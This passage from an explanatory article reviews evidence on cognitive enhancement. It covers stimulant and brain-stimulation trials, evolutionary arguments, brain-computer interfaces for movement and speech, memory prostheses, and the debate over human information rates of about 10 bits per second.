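People who made more productive moves than average on placebo tended to make less productive moves than average on each drug, and vice versa. This reversal is striking, but it is the least certain result. Methylphenidate and dexamphetamine affect the brain in similar ways, yet people who did relatively well on one tended to do relatively badly on the other. This is hard to explain and suggests that the estimates for individuals are less reliable than the averages. The volunteers had no history of taking such drugs and received fairly high doses, so regular users might do better.

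### Effects on separate abilities

Results are somewhat more favourable in shorter tests. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies of single doses in people who had slept normally. The table gives the average gain over placebo in standard deviations, with asterisks marking statistically significant results.

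| Ability | Methylphenidate | Modafinil | Dexamphetamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests together | 0.21* | 0.12* | 0.21 |
| Recall | 0.43* | 0.09 | −0.10 |
| Sustained attention | 0.42* | −0.13 | 1.08 |
| Holding back a response | 0.27* | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Updating working memory | 0.06 | 0.28* | 0.03 |
| Spatial working memory | −0.14 | 0.21 | −0.01 |

The largest estimate in the table is unreliable because it comes from three studies of dexamphetamine whose results varied so much that the true effect could be anywhere from −0.40 to 2.55. The best-supported large effect is methylphenidate's effect on recall, which would move an average person ahead of about 17 more people in every hundred on a memory test.

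Even these gains may be overstated. Roberts and colleagues left out 22 published papers that did not report enough data, and many of those had found no effect. Ilieva, Hook and Farah (2015), in *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory*, combined 48 studies of methylphenidate and amphetamine. They also found the largest benefit in memory tested an hour or more after learning, but saw signs that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished. They suggested that healthy people may take stimulants more for energy and motivation than for better thinking.

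*Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (2025) describes a trial of whether the drug, which may improve recall, also helps with exams. The 75 participants studied for an exam one day and took it the next. Some took 20 mg before studying, some took it before the exam, and the rest had only placebos. The groups did equally well. But each had only about 25 people, so the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an improvement of 0.43 standard deviations. The result rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

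### Whether people who start low gain most

Many researchers think stimulants help people with low baselines most. The usual explanation is that dopamine and noradrenaline, the brain chemicals these drugs raise, work best at a middle level. A stimulant moves someone with too little towards that level, but moves someone already there past it. *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a 2015 review, concludes that methylphenidate and modafinil both seem to help low performers more.

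Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, examined brain scans of 5,795 American children aged 8 to 11, of whom 337 had taken a stimulant that morning. The drugs were associated with differences in brain regions involved in wakefulness and in anticipating rewards, but not in the networks that direct attention. The pattern resembled that of children who slept longer. Children with ADHD who took a stimulant had better grades and test scores than those who did not. Children who slept too little also had better grades if they took a stimulant. Well-rested children without ADHD had faster reactions on a stimulant, but no better grades or test scores.

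Nobody assigned these children to take the drugs, so other differences between families could have contributed. Still, the findings fit the knapsack experiment, in which people tried harder without choosing better. They also suggest that some apparent enhancement is just relief from tiredness.

It is less clear whether healthy, rested people with below-average scores benefit. Someone who does badly on the placebo day partly through bad luck will probably do better on any other day, with or without a drug, so sorting people by their placebo scores can be misleading. Sorting them by a separate test of ability avoids this problem. Bowman and colleagues gave their volunteers four such tests, including ones for working memory and reaction time, and the scores did not predict who would benefit on the knapsack problems.

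### Currents through the scalp

A nerve cell fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. Researchers can shift that voltage slightly by passing a weak current between electrodes on the scalp. The current spreads over a wide area, whereas implanted electrodes can reach small groups of cells.

*Anodal High-definition Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Over the Left (but not Right) Parietal Cortex Facilitates Mental Arithmetic* describes three common methods of electrical brain stimulation. Transcranial direct current stimulation uses a steady current, typically of 0.5 to 2 milliamps. It is thought to bring brain cells near the positive electrode closer to firing, without making them fire, and to have the opposite effect near the negative electrode. Alternating current stimulation uses a current that changes direction at a chosen frequency, to try to influence a brain rhythm. Random noise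 stimulation uses a current that changes unpredictably.

Adding noise to a brain may help through stochastic resonance, in which noise makes a weak signal easier to detect. Suppose a cell needs an input of 10 to fire and receives 9. Noise that varies between −2 and 2 will sometimes push it over the threshold. An input of 5 would still be too weak, and an input of 15 would make the cell fire without noise. If this explanation is right, noise should help most in people whose relevant signals are slightly too weak.

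Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues (*Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation*, 2025) tested random noise stimulation on 72 healthy young adults who practised arithmetic for five days. The participants solved some problems with a new procedure and memorised the answers to others. One group received stimulation over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain that people use for planning and working memory. A second group received it over the parietal cortex, further back, and a third had sham stimulation, in which the equipment was in place but delivered no real treatment.

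Prefrontal stimulation made people faster at problems they solved with a procedure, but not at memorised ones. The published estimates imply an advantage of about half a second at the start, when the sham group took about three seconds. By the fifth day the advantage had shrunk to between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, possibly because the sham group was catching up, though the narrowing was not quite statistically significant. Parietal stimulation had no significant effect, but its estimated benefit was more than half as large as that of prefrontal stimulation, so the study is weak evidence that location matters.

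People whose frontal and parietal activity was less closely linked beforehand gained most from prefrontal stimulation. In the sham group, people with these weaker links learned the procedure less well. This fits stochastic resonance, but the stimulation didn't measurably change the brain chemicals that Zacharopoulos and colleagues expected it to. They also found no evidence that it improved working memory, and they don't know how long the benefit lasted.

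*Long-Term Enhancement of Brain Function and Cognition Using Cognitive Training*, published in 2013, reported that random noise improved both calculation and memorised arithmetic, and that the gain in calculation remained months later. The 2025 experiment used much the same task and reproduced the first benefit but not the second. Results outside arithmetic are also inconsistent. Romanska and colleagues reported in 2015 that random noise helped people recognise faces, but Willis and colleagues could not reproduce this in 2019 using different faces and a different current strength.

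Recent trials have not settled whether brain stimulation improves cognition. In *Differing effectiveness of transcranial random noise stimulation and transcranial direct current stimulation*, a 2024 trial with 120 adults, the group given random noise did better at a working memory task during stimulation. Rosato, Sala and colleagues (2025), in *Repetitive Gamma-tACS Improves the Reaction Times of Healthy Young Adults*, found faster responses after alternating current, but they had only 35 participants, and some experimenters knew which treatment participants received. *Effects on nonverbal numerical acuity performance*, a preregistered 2025 study, found no significant effect of one session of random noise in its main analysis. It still calls the method promising because of favourable comparisons between some pairs of groups, but checking many pairs makes a chance result more likely.

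A large study of direct current stimulation and learning is under way at several research centres. *Multimodal imaging-based targeting approach for network-level brain stimulation* (2026) describes its first phase, which used only sham stimulation to measure how much people's results vary between sessions. Researchers running small trials can easily mistake that variation for an effect of stimulation.

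### Algernon's law

Evolution gives us a general reason to expect little from simple changes to a healthy brain. If such a change made people more intelligent without drawbacks, and intelligence helped them have children, it would probably have evolved already. This argument is called Algernon's law, after Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation makes a mouse and then a man brilliant before both decline.

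Methylphenidate works partly by blocking a protein that clears away dopamine. A mutation that reduced the amount of this protein could have a similar effect for life. If more dopamine simply made people think better, such a mutation should have spread. Evolution could also have made nerve cells fire more easily, so the same argument applies to stimulating the brain through the scalp.

The law has several exceptions. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg propose asking why people have not already evolved a given enhancement. A good answer is reason to think the enhancement could work. Benson-Tilsen's list of ways around the law overlaps with theirs.

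One possible answer is that using more energy matters less now than it once did. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, or roughly 300 kilocalories a day. A change that raised this by a tenth would require another 30 kilocalories a day, less than half a slice of bread provides. That might have mattered in a famine, but most people in rich countries would never notice it.

People also want different things from what evolution favours. A mutation that made people better at mathematics but left them with fewer children would tend to disappear, even if everyone who had it was glad of it.

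Evolution may have been unable to produce other improvements. It works through small changes that must each survive, and it never had metal wires or computers. It can also be slow to adapt to new conditions. Benson-Tilsen adds that people could select for intelligence more strongly than nature did, and that recent evolution may even have selected against very high intelligence.

These exceptions weaken the law's case against implants and genetic selection more than its case against stimulants. Evolution could easily have raised dopamine, so the most plausible exception for stimulants is that modern life rewards different behaviour from the environment in which people evolved. Caffeine, for example, blocks the effects of adenosine, a chemical that builds up while people are awake and makes them sleepy. Being permanently less sleepy would probably have been harmful, but an office worker can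 use caffeine to be more alert at nine in the morning and still sleep at night. The benefit is real but limited, and regular users develop tolerance, get headaches when they stop and sometimes sleep worse.

This explanation is easy to give because everyone already knows that caffeine works. If caffeine had failed, the law would have explained that just as well. The law is therefore a reason to doubt claims of large gains with no drawbacks, but it can't replace a trial.

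Iodine shows how someone could misuse the law. The body needs it to make thyroid hormones, which a child's brain needs to develop before and after birth. In a 2005 meta-analysis of Chinese studies, Qian and colleagues found that children in places with severe iodine shortages scored about 12 IQ points lower than children with enough. Some of that gap may reflect poverty, but iodine deficiency does harm the brain. Evolution can't put iodine into soil that lacks it, so it would be a mistake to dismiss iodised salt on the grounds that evolution would already have found any easy way to raise intelligence. Adding iodine to salt prevents a deficiency without redesigning the brain, and people who already get enough do not become more intelligent by eating more.

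## Brain implants that restore movement and speech

Most of the brain implants now in human trials make up for a loss, much as iodised salt makes up for a deficiency. They are brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which connect the brain to a computer by recording its signals or sending signals into it. People who cannot move or speak use them to control a cursor or produce words. The gain can be enormous for these people, but so far it has brought them closer to what others do with a mouse or a voice, and not much beyond that.

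The best-known BCI is the N1 implant from Neuralink, a company Elon Musk founded in 2016. Musk hopes that healthy people will eventually use implants to keep up with AI, but everyone who has the N1 so far is severely disabled, according to *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain* (Forlini, 2026).

The N1 records from the motor cortex, the strip of brain that sends commands to the muscles. A spinal cord injury stops these commands from reaching the muscles, but the cortex can keep producing them for years. Researchers on the BrainGate project tested this in 2004 and 2005, when they gave implants with 96 working electrodes to two men who had injured their spinal cords three and five years earlier. *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* reports that this type of implant let people open email and operate a television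 with a cursor. The first man reached between 73 and 95 per cent of the targets on a screen, taking 2.5 seconds on average.

### From an intended movement to a click

In *The Merge*, Vance describes how a surgeon removes a circular piece of skull and a robot sews the N1's threads into the motor cortex. Each of the 64 threads is thinner than a hair and has 16 electrodes, for a total of 1,024. The implant is about the size of a coin and sends data to a computer wirelessly.

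When a nerve cell fires, the voltage around it changes for about a thousandth of a second. An electrode very close to the cell can detect this change, called a spike. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) explain in detail how they turn spikes into commands. They used a different implant, with 256 electrodes on short silicon needles, but the principle is the same.

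Their computer measures the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second and removes the noise that neighbouring electrodes share. It counts a spike whenever the voltage dips by more than 4.5 times its usual fluctuation, and totals the spikes in each bin of 10 to 20 milliseconds. It also measures the signal's average power, which can include activity from cells too far away to produce distinct spikes. Each bin therefore has two numbers per electrode, or 512 in all.

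A program called a decoder turns these numbers into a movement. Suppose electrode A usually detects 3 spikes in a tenth of a second and electrode B usually detects 4. When the person tries to move right, A's count rises to 5 and B's falls to 2. A simple decoder multiplies each change by a weight, say 10 for A and −10 for B, and adds the results:

10 × (5 − 3) + (−10) × (2 − 4) = 40

The cursor then moves 40 pixels to the right. The decoder uses another set of weights for up and down. A real decoder combines signals from hundreds of electrodes because each cell is noisy.

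The weights differ between people and need regular adjustment, so the user has to calibrate the decoder. In *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* (2025), the computer moved a cursor to targets and back while a paralysed man tried to move his thumb or finger as if pushing a game controller's stick. The researchers knew where the cursor was going at each moment, so they could find the weights that best linked his brain activity to its movement. He then controlled the cursor himself. It moved slowly at first, and the computer sometimes helped to steer.

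When Card and colleagues replaced a simple weighted sum with a neural network, the time their participant needed to gain control each day fell from 2 minutes to 0.8, and his total daily calibration time fell from 17 minutes to 9.

To click, the user attempts a different movement, such as squeezing the hand, which a separate decoder recognises. Neuralink has also worked on linking several intended movements to the left, right and middle mouse buttons. With practice, the user may stop thinking about hands. Leigh Hochberg, a neurologist who has run many BCI trials, says in Scientific American's *What It's like to Live with a Brain Chip* that a device is probably working well if people can't explain how they just did something.

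### The first Neuralink recipient

Noland Arbaugh became the first person to receive an N1 on 28 January 2024, in Phoenix, Arizona. An accident at a lake in 2016 had paralysed him from the neck down. Before the operation, he operated a tablet with a stick held in his mouth. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) explains that a caregiver had to put the stick in place, that it worked only when he was upright, and that he couldn't speak normally while using it. With the implant, he could lie in bed and play chess or *Civilization VI* with friends. He used it for 69 hours in one week, 35 of them in research sessions.

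In the weeks after the surgery, some of the threads pulled out of Arbaugh's brain. Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient* reports that about 870 of the 1,024 electrodes stopped working. His best daily score on a test of cursor control fell to around 2, compared with about 10 for a mouse user. He asked whether Neuralink could remove, repair or replace the implant, but its medical team preferred to avoid another brain operation and learn more first.

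Neuralink changed the software instead. It made the recording more sensitive to the combined activity of groups of cells, improved the decoder and redesigned the controls on the screen. Arbaugh's scores rose again and settled at about 8, compared with 4.6 in his first session.

Cursor control evidently needs far fewer electrodes than the N1 carries, since Arbaugh did better with roughly 150 than he had at the start. The repair also shows how much faster people can improve a program than an implant. But a decoder can only use signals that electrodes still pick up, so the repair would not have worked if all the threads had come out.

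For the second recipient, a former car technician called Alex, surgeons reduced brain movement during the operation and left a smaller gap between the implant and the brain's surface. The *PRIME Study Progress Update* reports that no threads retracted. Alex could move a cursor within five minutes of connecting the implant, and on the second day he designed a charger mount, which the team then 3D-printed. Even so, Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that most of the electrodes did not work. An electrode that stays in place can still be too far from any active cell to be useful.

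Thread retraction is a problem with the N1's flexible threads, not with implants in general. In Card and colleagues' study, which used rigid needles, over 90 per cent of the electrodes were still detecting spikes more than 19 months after implantation.

### Measuring control in bits per second

Arbaugh's scores come from Webgrid, a game in which players click targets on a grid as fast as they can. The score is a bit rate, the amount of information passed through a channel per second. *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* gives the usual formula, in which N is the number of targets:

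bit rate = log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) ÷ seconds

The logarithm is the number of yes-or-no choices needed to single out one target. The formula subtracts each wrong click as if it were a typing error that the user must delete with another click.

Neuralink's grid has 35 rows and 35 columns, or 1,225 targets. If a player makes 52 correct clicks and 2 wrong ones in a minute, the net is 50. The logarithm of 1,224 to base 2 is about 10.26, so the bit rate is 10.26 × 50 ÷ 60, or about 8.5 bits per second. According to the company's *Play Webgrid* page, the score also depends on how many types of click the player uses, so this calculation applies to a game with only one type.

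Neuralink's engineers score about 10 bits per second with a mouse, which takes 58 or 59 net correct clicks a minute on the same grid. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), people without disabilities typically score 8 to 10, and several Neuralink participants have exceeded that range. One of them, Nick, passed 10 within a week of starting and used his cursor to direct a robot arm that fed him. Three people tested at Stanford in 2017 scored 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second. The best N1 users can point and click about as well as someone using a mouse, but these are record scores and the average user may do worse.

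Bit rates from different tests are hard to compare. Fifty net clicks a minute on a grid of 36 large squares would give only 4.3 bits per second, half of what the same speed would give on Neuralink's grid. Large squares are easier to hit, but how much easier depends on the device. On a grid of 196 small squares, Card and colleagues' participant scored 2.9 bits per second with his implant and only 0.8 with a camera-based eye tracker. On a grid of 36 larger squares, however, he scored 1.7 with the implant and 2.6 with the eye tracker. Someone who mainly needs to press large buttons might do better with an eye tracker than with an implant that requires brain surgery.

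Even a mouse's score depends on the test. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* used a different measure, on which a mouse scored about 5 to 6 bits per second and Brainfingers, a headband that requires no surgery, scored less than 0.5. The ratio between these two scores is informative, but the 0.5 is not comparable to Arbaugh's 8.

In *Think Fast*, Paradromics, a Neuralink competitor, advertises more than 200 bits per second on its own benchmark, in which researchers played sounds to sheep and identified the sounds from the animals' brain activity. The benchmark measures how much information the electrodes can pick up, not how fast a person can express a choice, so the company's comparison with Neuralink's cursor scores is misleading.

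On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), Musk said he expected rates of 100 or 1,000 bits per second in the coming years and perhaps a million within five years. On Neuralink's grid, 100 bits per second would require almost ten correct clicks every second. A person can't choose targets that fast, so such rates would have to come from something other than pointing.

### Turning attempted speech into words

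Spelling out sentences with a cursor is slow. Speech BCIs instead record from the parts of the motor cortex that control the lips, tongue, jaw and voice box while the person tries to talk. In Card and colleagues' system, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which of 39 English speech sounds the person is attempting, if any. A language model then searches for the most likely sentence, using a vocabulary of 125,000 words. If the sounds fit "I ate a bear" and "I ate a pear" equally well, the system outputs "I ate a pear" because that sentence is more likely in English.

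The language model corrects many mistakes, but it makes the remaining ones hard to spot because a wrong sentence can be fluent. In Card and colleagues' study, the participant marked the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only mostly correct.

In 2023, two groups reported the first fast speech BCIs with large vocabularies. Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford placed electrodes inside the cortex of a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Sean Metzger and colleagues in San Francisco laid a sheet of electrodes on the brain of a woman who had lost her speech after a stroke. In 2024, a group at the University of California, Davis, reported much better accuracy in a man with ALS, known as T15. Card and colleagues' 2026 paper follows the same man.

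| System | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| San Francisco, 2023 | 1,024 | 78 | 25% |
| Davis, 2024 | 125,000 | 32 | 2.5% |
| Davis, 2026, trying to speak aloud | 125,000 | 31 | under 1% |
| Davis, 2026, mouthing silently | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% |

Since 2023, the error rate has fallen from one word in four to fewer than one in a hundred. Speed has not improved in the same way. T15 made the fewest errors when he tried to produce sound, but this slowed him down, and he came to prefer mouthing the words because it tired him less. All of these systems are still much slower than ordinary conversation, which runs at about 150 words per minute.

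The most valuable results of the 2026 study come from T15's use of the system outside the tests. He used it at home for more than 3,800 hours without a researcher present, held a full-time job, and produced almost two million words at an average of 56 per minute. His other methods of communication had been slower. He averaged 6.3 words per minute with a head-controlled mouse and 6.8 with the help of people who had learned to understand his speech.

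Accuracy was lower at home than in the tests, where he only had to repeat sentences from a screen. He rated 53 per cent of his sentences as completely correct, corrected another 13 per cent, and rated 26 per cent as mostly correct, which leaves about 8 per cent that he considered wrong. Longer sentences gave the decoder more chances to make a mistake, and accuracy also varied with the topic and how tired he was.

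The system was also inconvenient. Wires ran through T15's skin to a cart of four computers, and his carers needed about 20 minutes each day to connect him. Card and colleagues point out that the system, which suited one man with one disease, might not suit other people.

Text on a screen also loses much of what a voice conveys, so two studies in 2025 turned brain activity directly into sound. Kaylo Littlejohn and colleagues, working with the woman from the San Francisco study, cut the delay before the first sound from about eight seconds to about one, and reached 47.5 words per minute with the 1,024-word vocabulary. Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues gave T15 a voice with a delay of only a few hundredths of a second. He could stress a word, raise his pitch to ask a question, and sing simple tunes. Listeners transcribing this voice got more than half of the words right, compared with almost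 none from his unaided speech. The voice is still far less accurate than his text, because the system produces sound before a language model can check the whole sentence.

All these systems require the user to try to speak. In another 2025 study, Erin Kunz and colleagues asked four people to imagine saying sentences without trying to move. The brain activity resembled that of attempted speech but was weaker, and the decoder, using a vocabulary of 125,000 words, got between 26 and 54 per cent of the words wrong. Decoding imagined speech could spare people a lot of effort, but a device might also broadcast words its user meant to keep private. Kunz and colleagues tested a safeguard that started decoding only when the user imagined an unusual password, which the system recognised more than 98 per cent of the time.

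People who cannot speak may not need a speech BCI if they can type quickly enough. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a system that decodes attempts to press the keys of an ordinary keyboard. One participant, who had a spinal cord injury, typed 22 words per minute with a word error rate of 1.6 per cent. A second, who had ALS, was slower. Neuralink is also testing the N1 for speech, in a trial that Veeva's *VOICE* lists with six participants.

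### Clear signals and surgical risk

Electrodes inside the cortex get the clearest signals because they are close enough to detect the spikes of single cells. But implanting them requires opening the skull and pushing them into brain tissue, which can cause bleeding or infection, and removing them requires another operation. Neuralink's British trial, described in the Health Research Authority's *GB PRIME*, includes optional surgery to remove the implant, and researchers will follow participants for three years after the first twelve months.

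The alternatives give up some of the signal to avoid some of the risk.

| Position of the sensor | What it detects | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the cortex (Neuralink) | Spikes from individual cells | Opening in the skull, electrodes enter the brain |
| On the brain's surface (Precision Neuroscience) | Combined activity of many cells | Opening in the skull, nothing enters the brain |
| Inside a vein (Synchron) | Fainter combined activity | Tube through a blood vessel |
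| Outside the brain (ultrasound) | Changes in blood flow | Usually a window in the skull |
| On the head (headbands and caps) | Weak, blurred electrical signals | None |

Surface electrodes can be good enough for speech, as the San Francisco results show, because speech movements involve a wide area of cortex. Precision Neuroscience makes a thin film with 1,024 electrodes that surgeons can slide through a narrow slit in the skull. After the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the film in 2025, BioWorld's *Precision Neuro leads BCI race following FDA clearance* ranked the company ahead of its competitors. But the clearance covers recordings of up to 30 days, so it does not allow the company to sell a permanent implant for home use.

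Synchron's Stentrode is a mesh tube fitted with electrodes. Doctors push it through a vein in the neck until it reaches a large vein next to the motor cortex, where it springs open against the wall. Forlini reports that 15 people have received one. The electrodes record through the wall of the vein, so they pick up the combined activity of very many cells. This signal is enough for someone to click or choose from a menu, but probably not for the fast pointing that Neuralink's users achieve.

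An implant placed in a vein avoids the skull but can still cause a blood clot. An early trial of this kind of device, Mayo Clinic's *INdependence Through Endovascular Neuroprosthetic Technology (INTENT)*, excludes people who have had a clot in the brain's large veins, or one elsewhere in the previous six months. Synchron reported no deaths or lasting disability caused by the device within a year in its own trial of six people.

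Ultrasound works differently, by detecting changes in blood flow across a wide region without touching the brain. Active brain cells draw in more blood. In 2023 researchers at the California Institute of Technology used ultrasound to work out which way monkeys were planning to move their eyes or hands. Blood flow changes a second or more after the cells fire, and this delay seriously hinders steering a cursor. The skull also blocks most of the sound, so the researchers had to remove a piece of it.

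A paralysed person may reasonably accept an operation that would let them control a cursor or speak. Whether a less invasive device is the better choice depends on what the person wants to do with it and which other tools, such as an eye tracker, already work for them.

### Permission to test and permission to sell

On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the FDA had approved the launch of LINK, which the company called the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. A pivotal trial is a late-stage study meant to give regulators enough evidence to decide whether a device is safe and effective. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA has approved the trial, not the implant. Neuralink is still not allowed to sell the N1, and its *Restore independence through clinical trials* page describes its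 devices as investigational.

The announcement said that people with ALS may be eligible and that more than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's studies, up from 21 in January. It gave no recruitment target or end date for LINK. AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026), a machine-generated news summary, reports that participants will be followed for 24 months after implantation. If that is right, complete results can't arrive before late 2028.

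ALS makes this a demanding test because it can destroy cells in the motor cortex, which a spinal cord injury leaves largely intact, so the signals might fade as the disease progresses. T15's signals remained stable for more than 19 months, which is encouraging, but he is one man with a different implant. LINK should also give a better idea of what a typical user can do than record Webgrid scores do.

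Synchron may still reach the American market first. Forlini says the two companies are about equally far along in the approval process, and Chad Bouton, who runs the BCI company Neuvotion, thinks the FDA might clear an implant within three or four years.

In March 2026, China's medical regulator approved the sale of an implant called NEO for people whose spinal cord injuries have left them unable to grasp objects. Neuracle, a Chinese company, developed it with Tsinghua University. Its eight electrodes rest on the tough membrane that covers the brain, and when the user tries to close a hand, an air-powered glove closes it. Recognising an attempt to grasp takes much less information than steering a cursor or producing a sentence, so NEO can work without anything being inserted into the brain itself.

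## Brain implants meant to improve thinking

Some researchers and companies hope that brain implants will eventually improve healthy minds as well as restore lost functions. Improving thinking would take more than extra electrodes and better software, because the implant would have to add something that the brain doesn't produce, rather than pick up existing commands as a speech implant does. Researchers have come closest to this with memory prostheses, which stimulate the brain to help it form memories.

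### The memory prosthesis

People need the hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, to form new memories of facts and events. One part of it, CA3, sends signals to another, CA1, which passes signals on to the rest of the brain. Disease or injury can disrupt these signals. Theodore Berger, Robert Hampson and their colleagues spent years developing a device that would record from CA3, calculate how a healthy CA1 would respond, and produce that response with electrical pulses.

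Hampson and colleagues (2018) tested the approach on people with epilepsy in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*. Doctors had already put electrodes in these patients' brains to find out where their seizures began. Each patient saw a picture, waited a short time, and tried to pick it out of a group of pictures while the electrodes recorded spikes from cells in CA3 and CA1.

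The researchers then built a mathematical model of how each patient's CA3 spikes led to CA1 spikes. Suppose a CA1 cell often fires just after CA3 cell A, and almost always does if cell B has fired too. The model gives A's spike a weight, and adds an extra weight when B has fired too. It adds up the weights for all the recent spikes and, if the total passes a threshold, predicts that the CA1 cell will fire. According to *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a review of memory prosthetics, this kind of model accurately predicted CA1 spikes in eight patients. When the patients repeated the task, the researchers stimulated CA1 with patterns taken from trials in which the patient had remembered correctly.

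*Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center, 2018) reports that patients' memory improved by 35 to 37 per cent over their baseline. This is a relative gain, so someone who had picked the right picture 50 times out of 100 would now pick it about 68 times. The 2018 study was a small pilot, but according to the review, patterns from the model work better than random stimulation of the same strength and frequency. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the pattern, not just on stimulating the hippocampus.

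The same laboratories then tried the method on people with a history of blows to the head or brain injury, in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) used a fixed stimulation pattern for each category of picture, such as animals or tools. Stimulation significantly changed memory in about 22 per cent of the combinations of patient and category, and improvements outnumbered declines by almost two to one. Nearly all the improvements were in people with poor memories who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, and in that group they outnumbered declines by more than four to one.

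A related programme, Restoring Active Memory, also found that stimulation helps most when memory is working badly. Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) gave 25 epilepsy patients lists of words to learn and stimulated the side of the brain only when a decoder predicted that the patient was about to forget a word. Recall improved by about 15 per cent. The psychologist Michael Kahana, who led the programme, said in an article by Remaly that they chose this timing because earlier work had shown that stimulating the brain while it was functioning well would probably make memory worse.

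Healthy people may therefore gain less than patients, or even lose. The evidence is mixed, though, because Berger's group had earlier improved memory in rats with an undamaged hippocampus. Remembering more pictures is also very different from reasoning better. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a 2026 review, calls current memory prostheses "largely exploratory" because scientists still don't fully understand how human memory works.

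### The case for more bandwidth

Elon Musk argues for putting implants in healthy people because he believes they think much faster than they can type or speak, and so will fall behind AI unless they get a faster connection to it. This argument doesn't depend on improving memory. "We have a bandwidth problem", he said in a 2018 interview. He thinks an implant could bypass the fingers and let people become "symbiotic with AI". *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes the interview in order to disagree with him.

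Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants a similar connection but hopes to avoid putting electrodes in the brain. R&D World describes his goal as thinking a thought and getting a response from ChatGPT. Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which launched in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors (Chowdhry, 2026, *Merge Labs*). The company wants to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience", and OpenAI promises in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) to help it with AI models for science.

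Merge Labs says on its hiring page that its devices will connect with nerve cells "using molecules instead of electrodes". Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reports that the founders are first exploring ultrasound combined with proteins that would strengthen nerve cells' signals. To make the cells produce these proteins, doctors would probably have to deliver new genes to the brain, which has its own risks. In January, Core Memory reported that the company had a couple of dozen employees and stressed that its work was at a very early stage.

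Ultrasound can cover much more of the brain than electrodes. Aleph, another company in this field, estimates in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain. Aleph has made a detailed three-dimensional image of a living person's brain through the intact skull, but the image shows blood vessels rather than thoughts. Zhang (2026), in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*, notes that ultrasound systems can already take a picture every 200 to 500 milliseconds, so they are limited by the delay before blood flow responds to brain activity rather than by imaging speed. Merge Labs' proteins might eventually avoid this delay if they signalled the activity of cells directly.

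### Ten bits per second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology, think Musk is wrong about the bottleneck. They estimate that people carry out almost any task at about 10 bits per second, whether or not it involves moving quickly.

Their main example is a very good typist copying a text at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each keystroke would carry almost five bits. But English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, and the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that each character carries only about one bit. With five letters to a word, the calculation is:

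2 words per second × 5 letters per word × 1 bit per letter = 10 bits per second

Typists rely on this predictability and become much slower when copying random letters. The calculation ignores how hard they press each key, because that doesn't affect the text.

Slow fingers can't be the whole explanation. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, then put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. One record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. Identifying one arrangement of the cube takes about 65 bits, so he took in about 12 bits per second. Making the moves took him only a little longer than studying the cube. If hands were much slower than minds, it would have taken far longer. Zheng and Meister collected estimates for many other activities.

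| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising a long string of 0s and 1s | 5 |
| Playing *Tetris* at expert level | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game *StarCraft* professionally | 10 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, counted by sounds | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The senses take in about a billion bits per second, and the brain discards all but about 10 of them. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes it had, and say he could use a telephone instead.

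### Replies to the estimate

Ten is only a rough average, since the values in the table range from 5 to 50. The result also depends on what counts as a separate choice. *What Needs to be Known* (2025), a paper comparing human speech with animal communication, cites estimates of 39 bits per second for the sounds of speech and 13 for the words. Choosing a word settles most of its sounds, so the lower figure is probably closer to the speed of thought.

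Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give a "vastly higher" rate. But he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, the kind that matter for working with AI.

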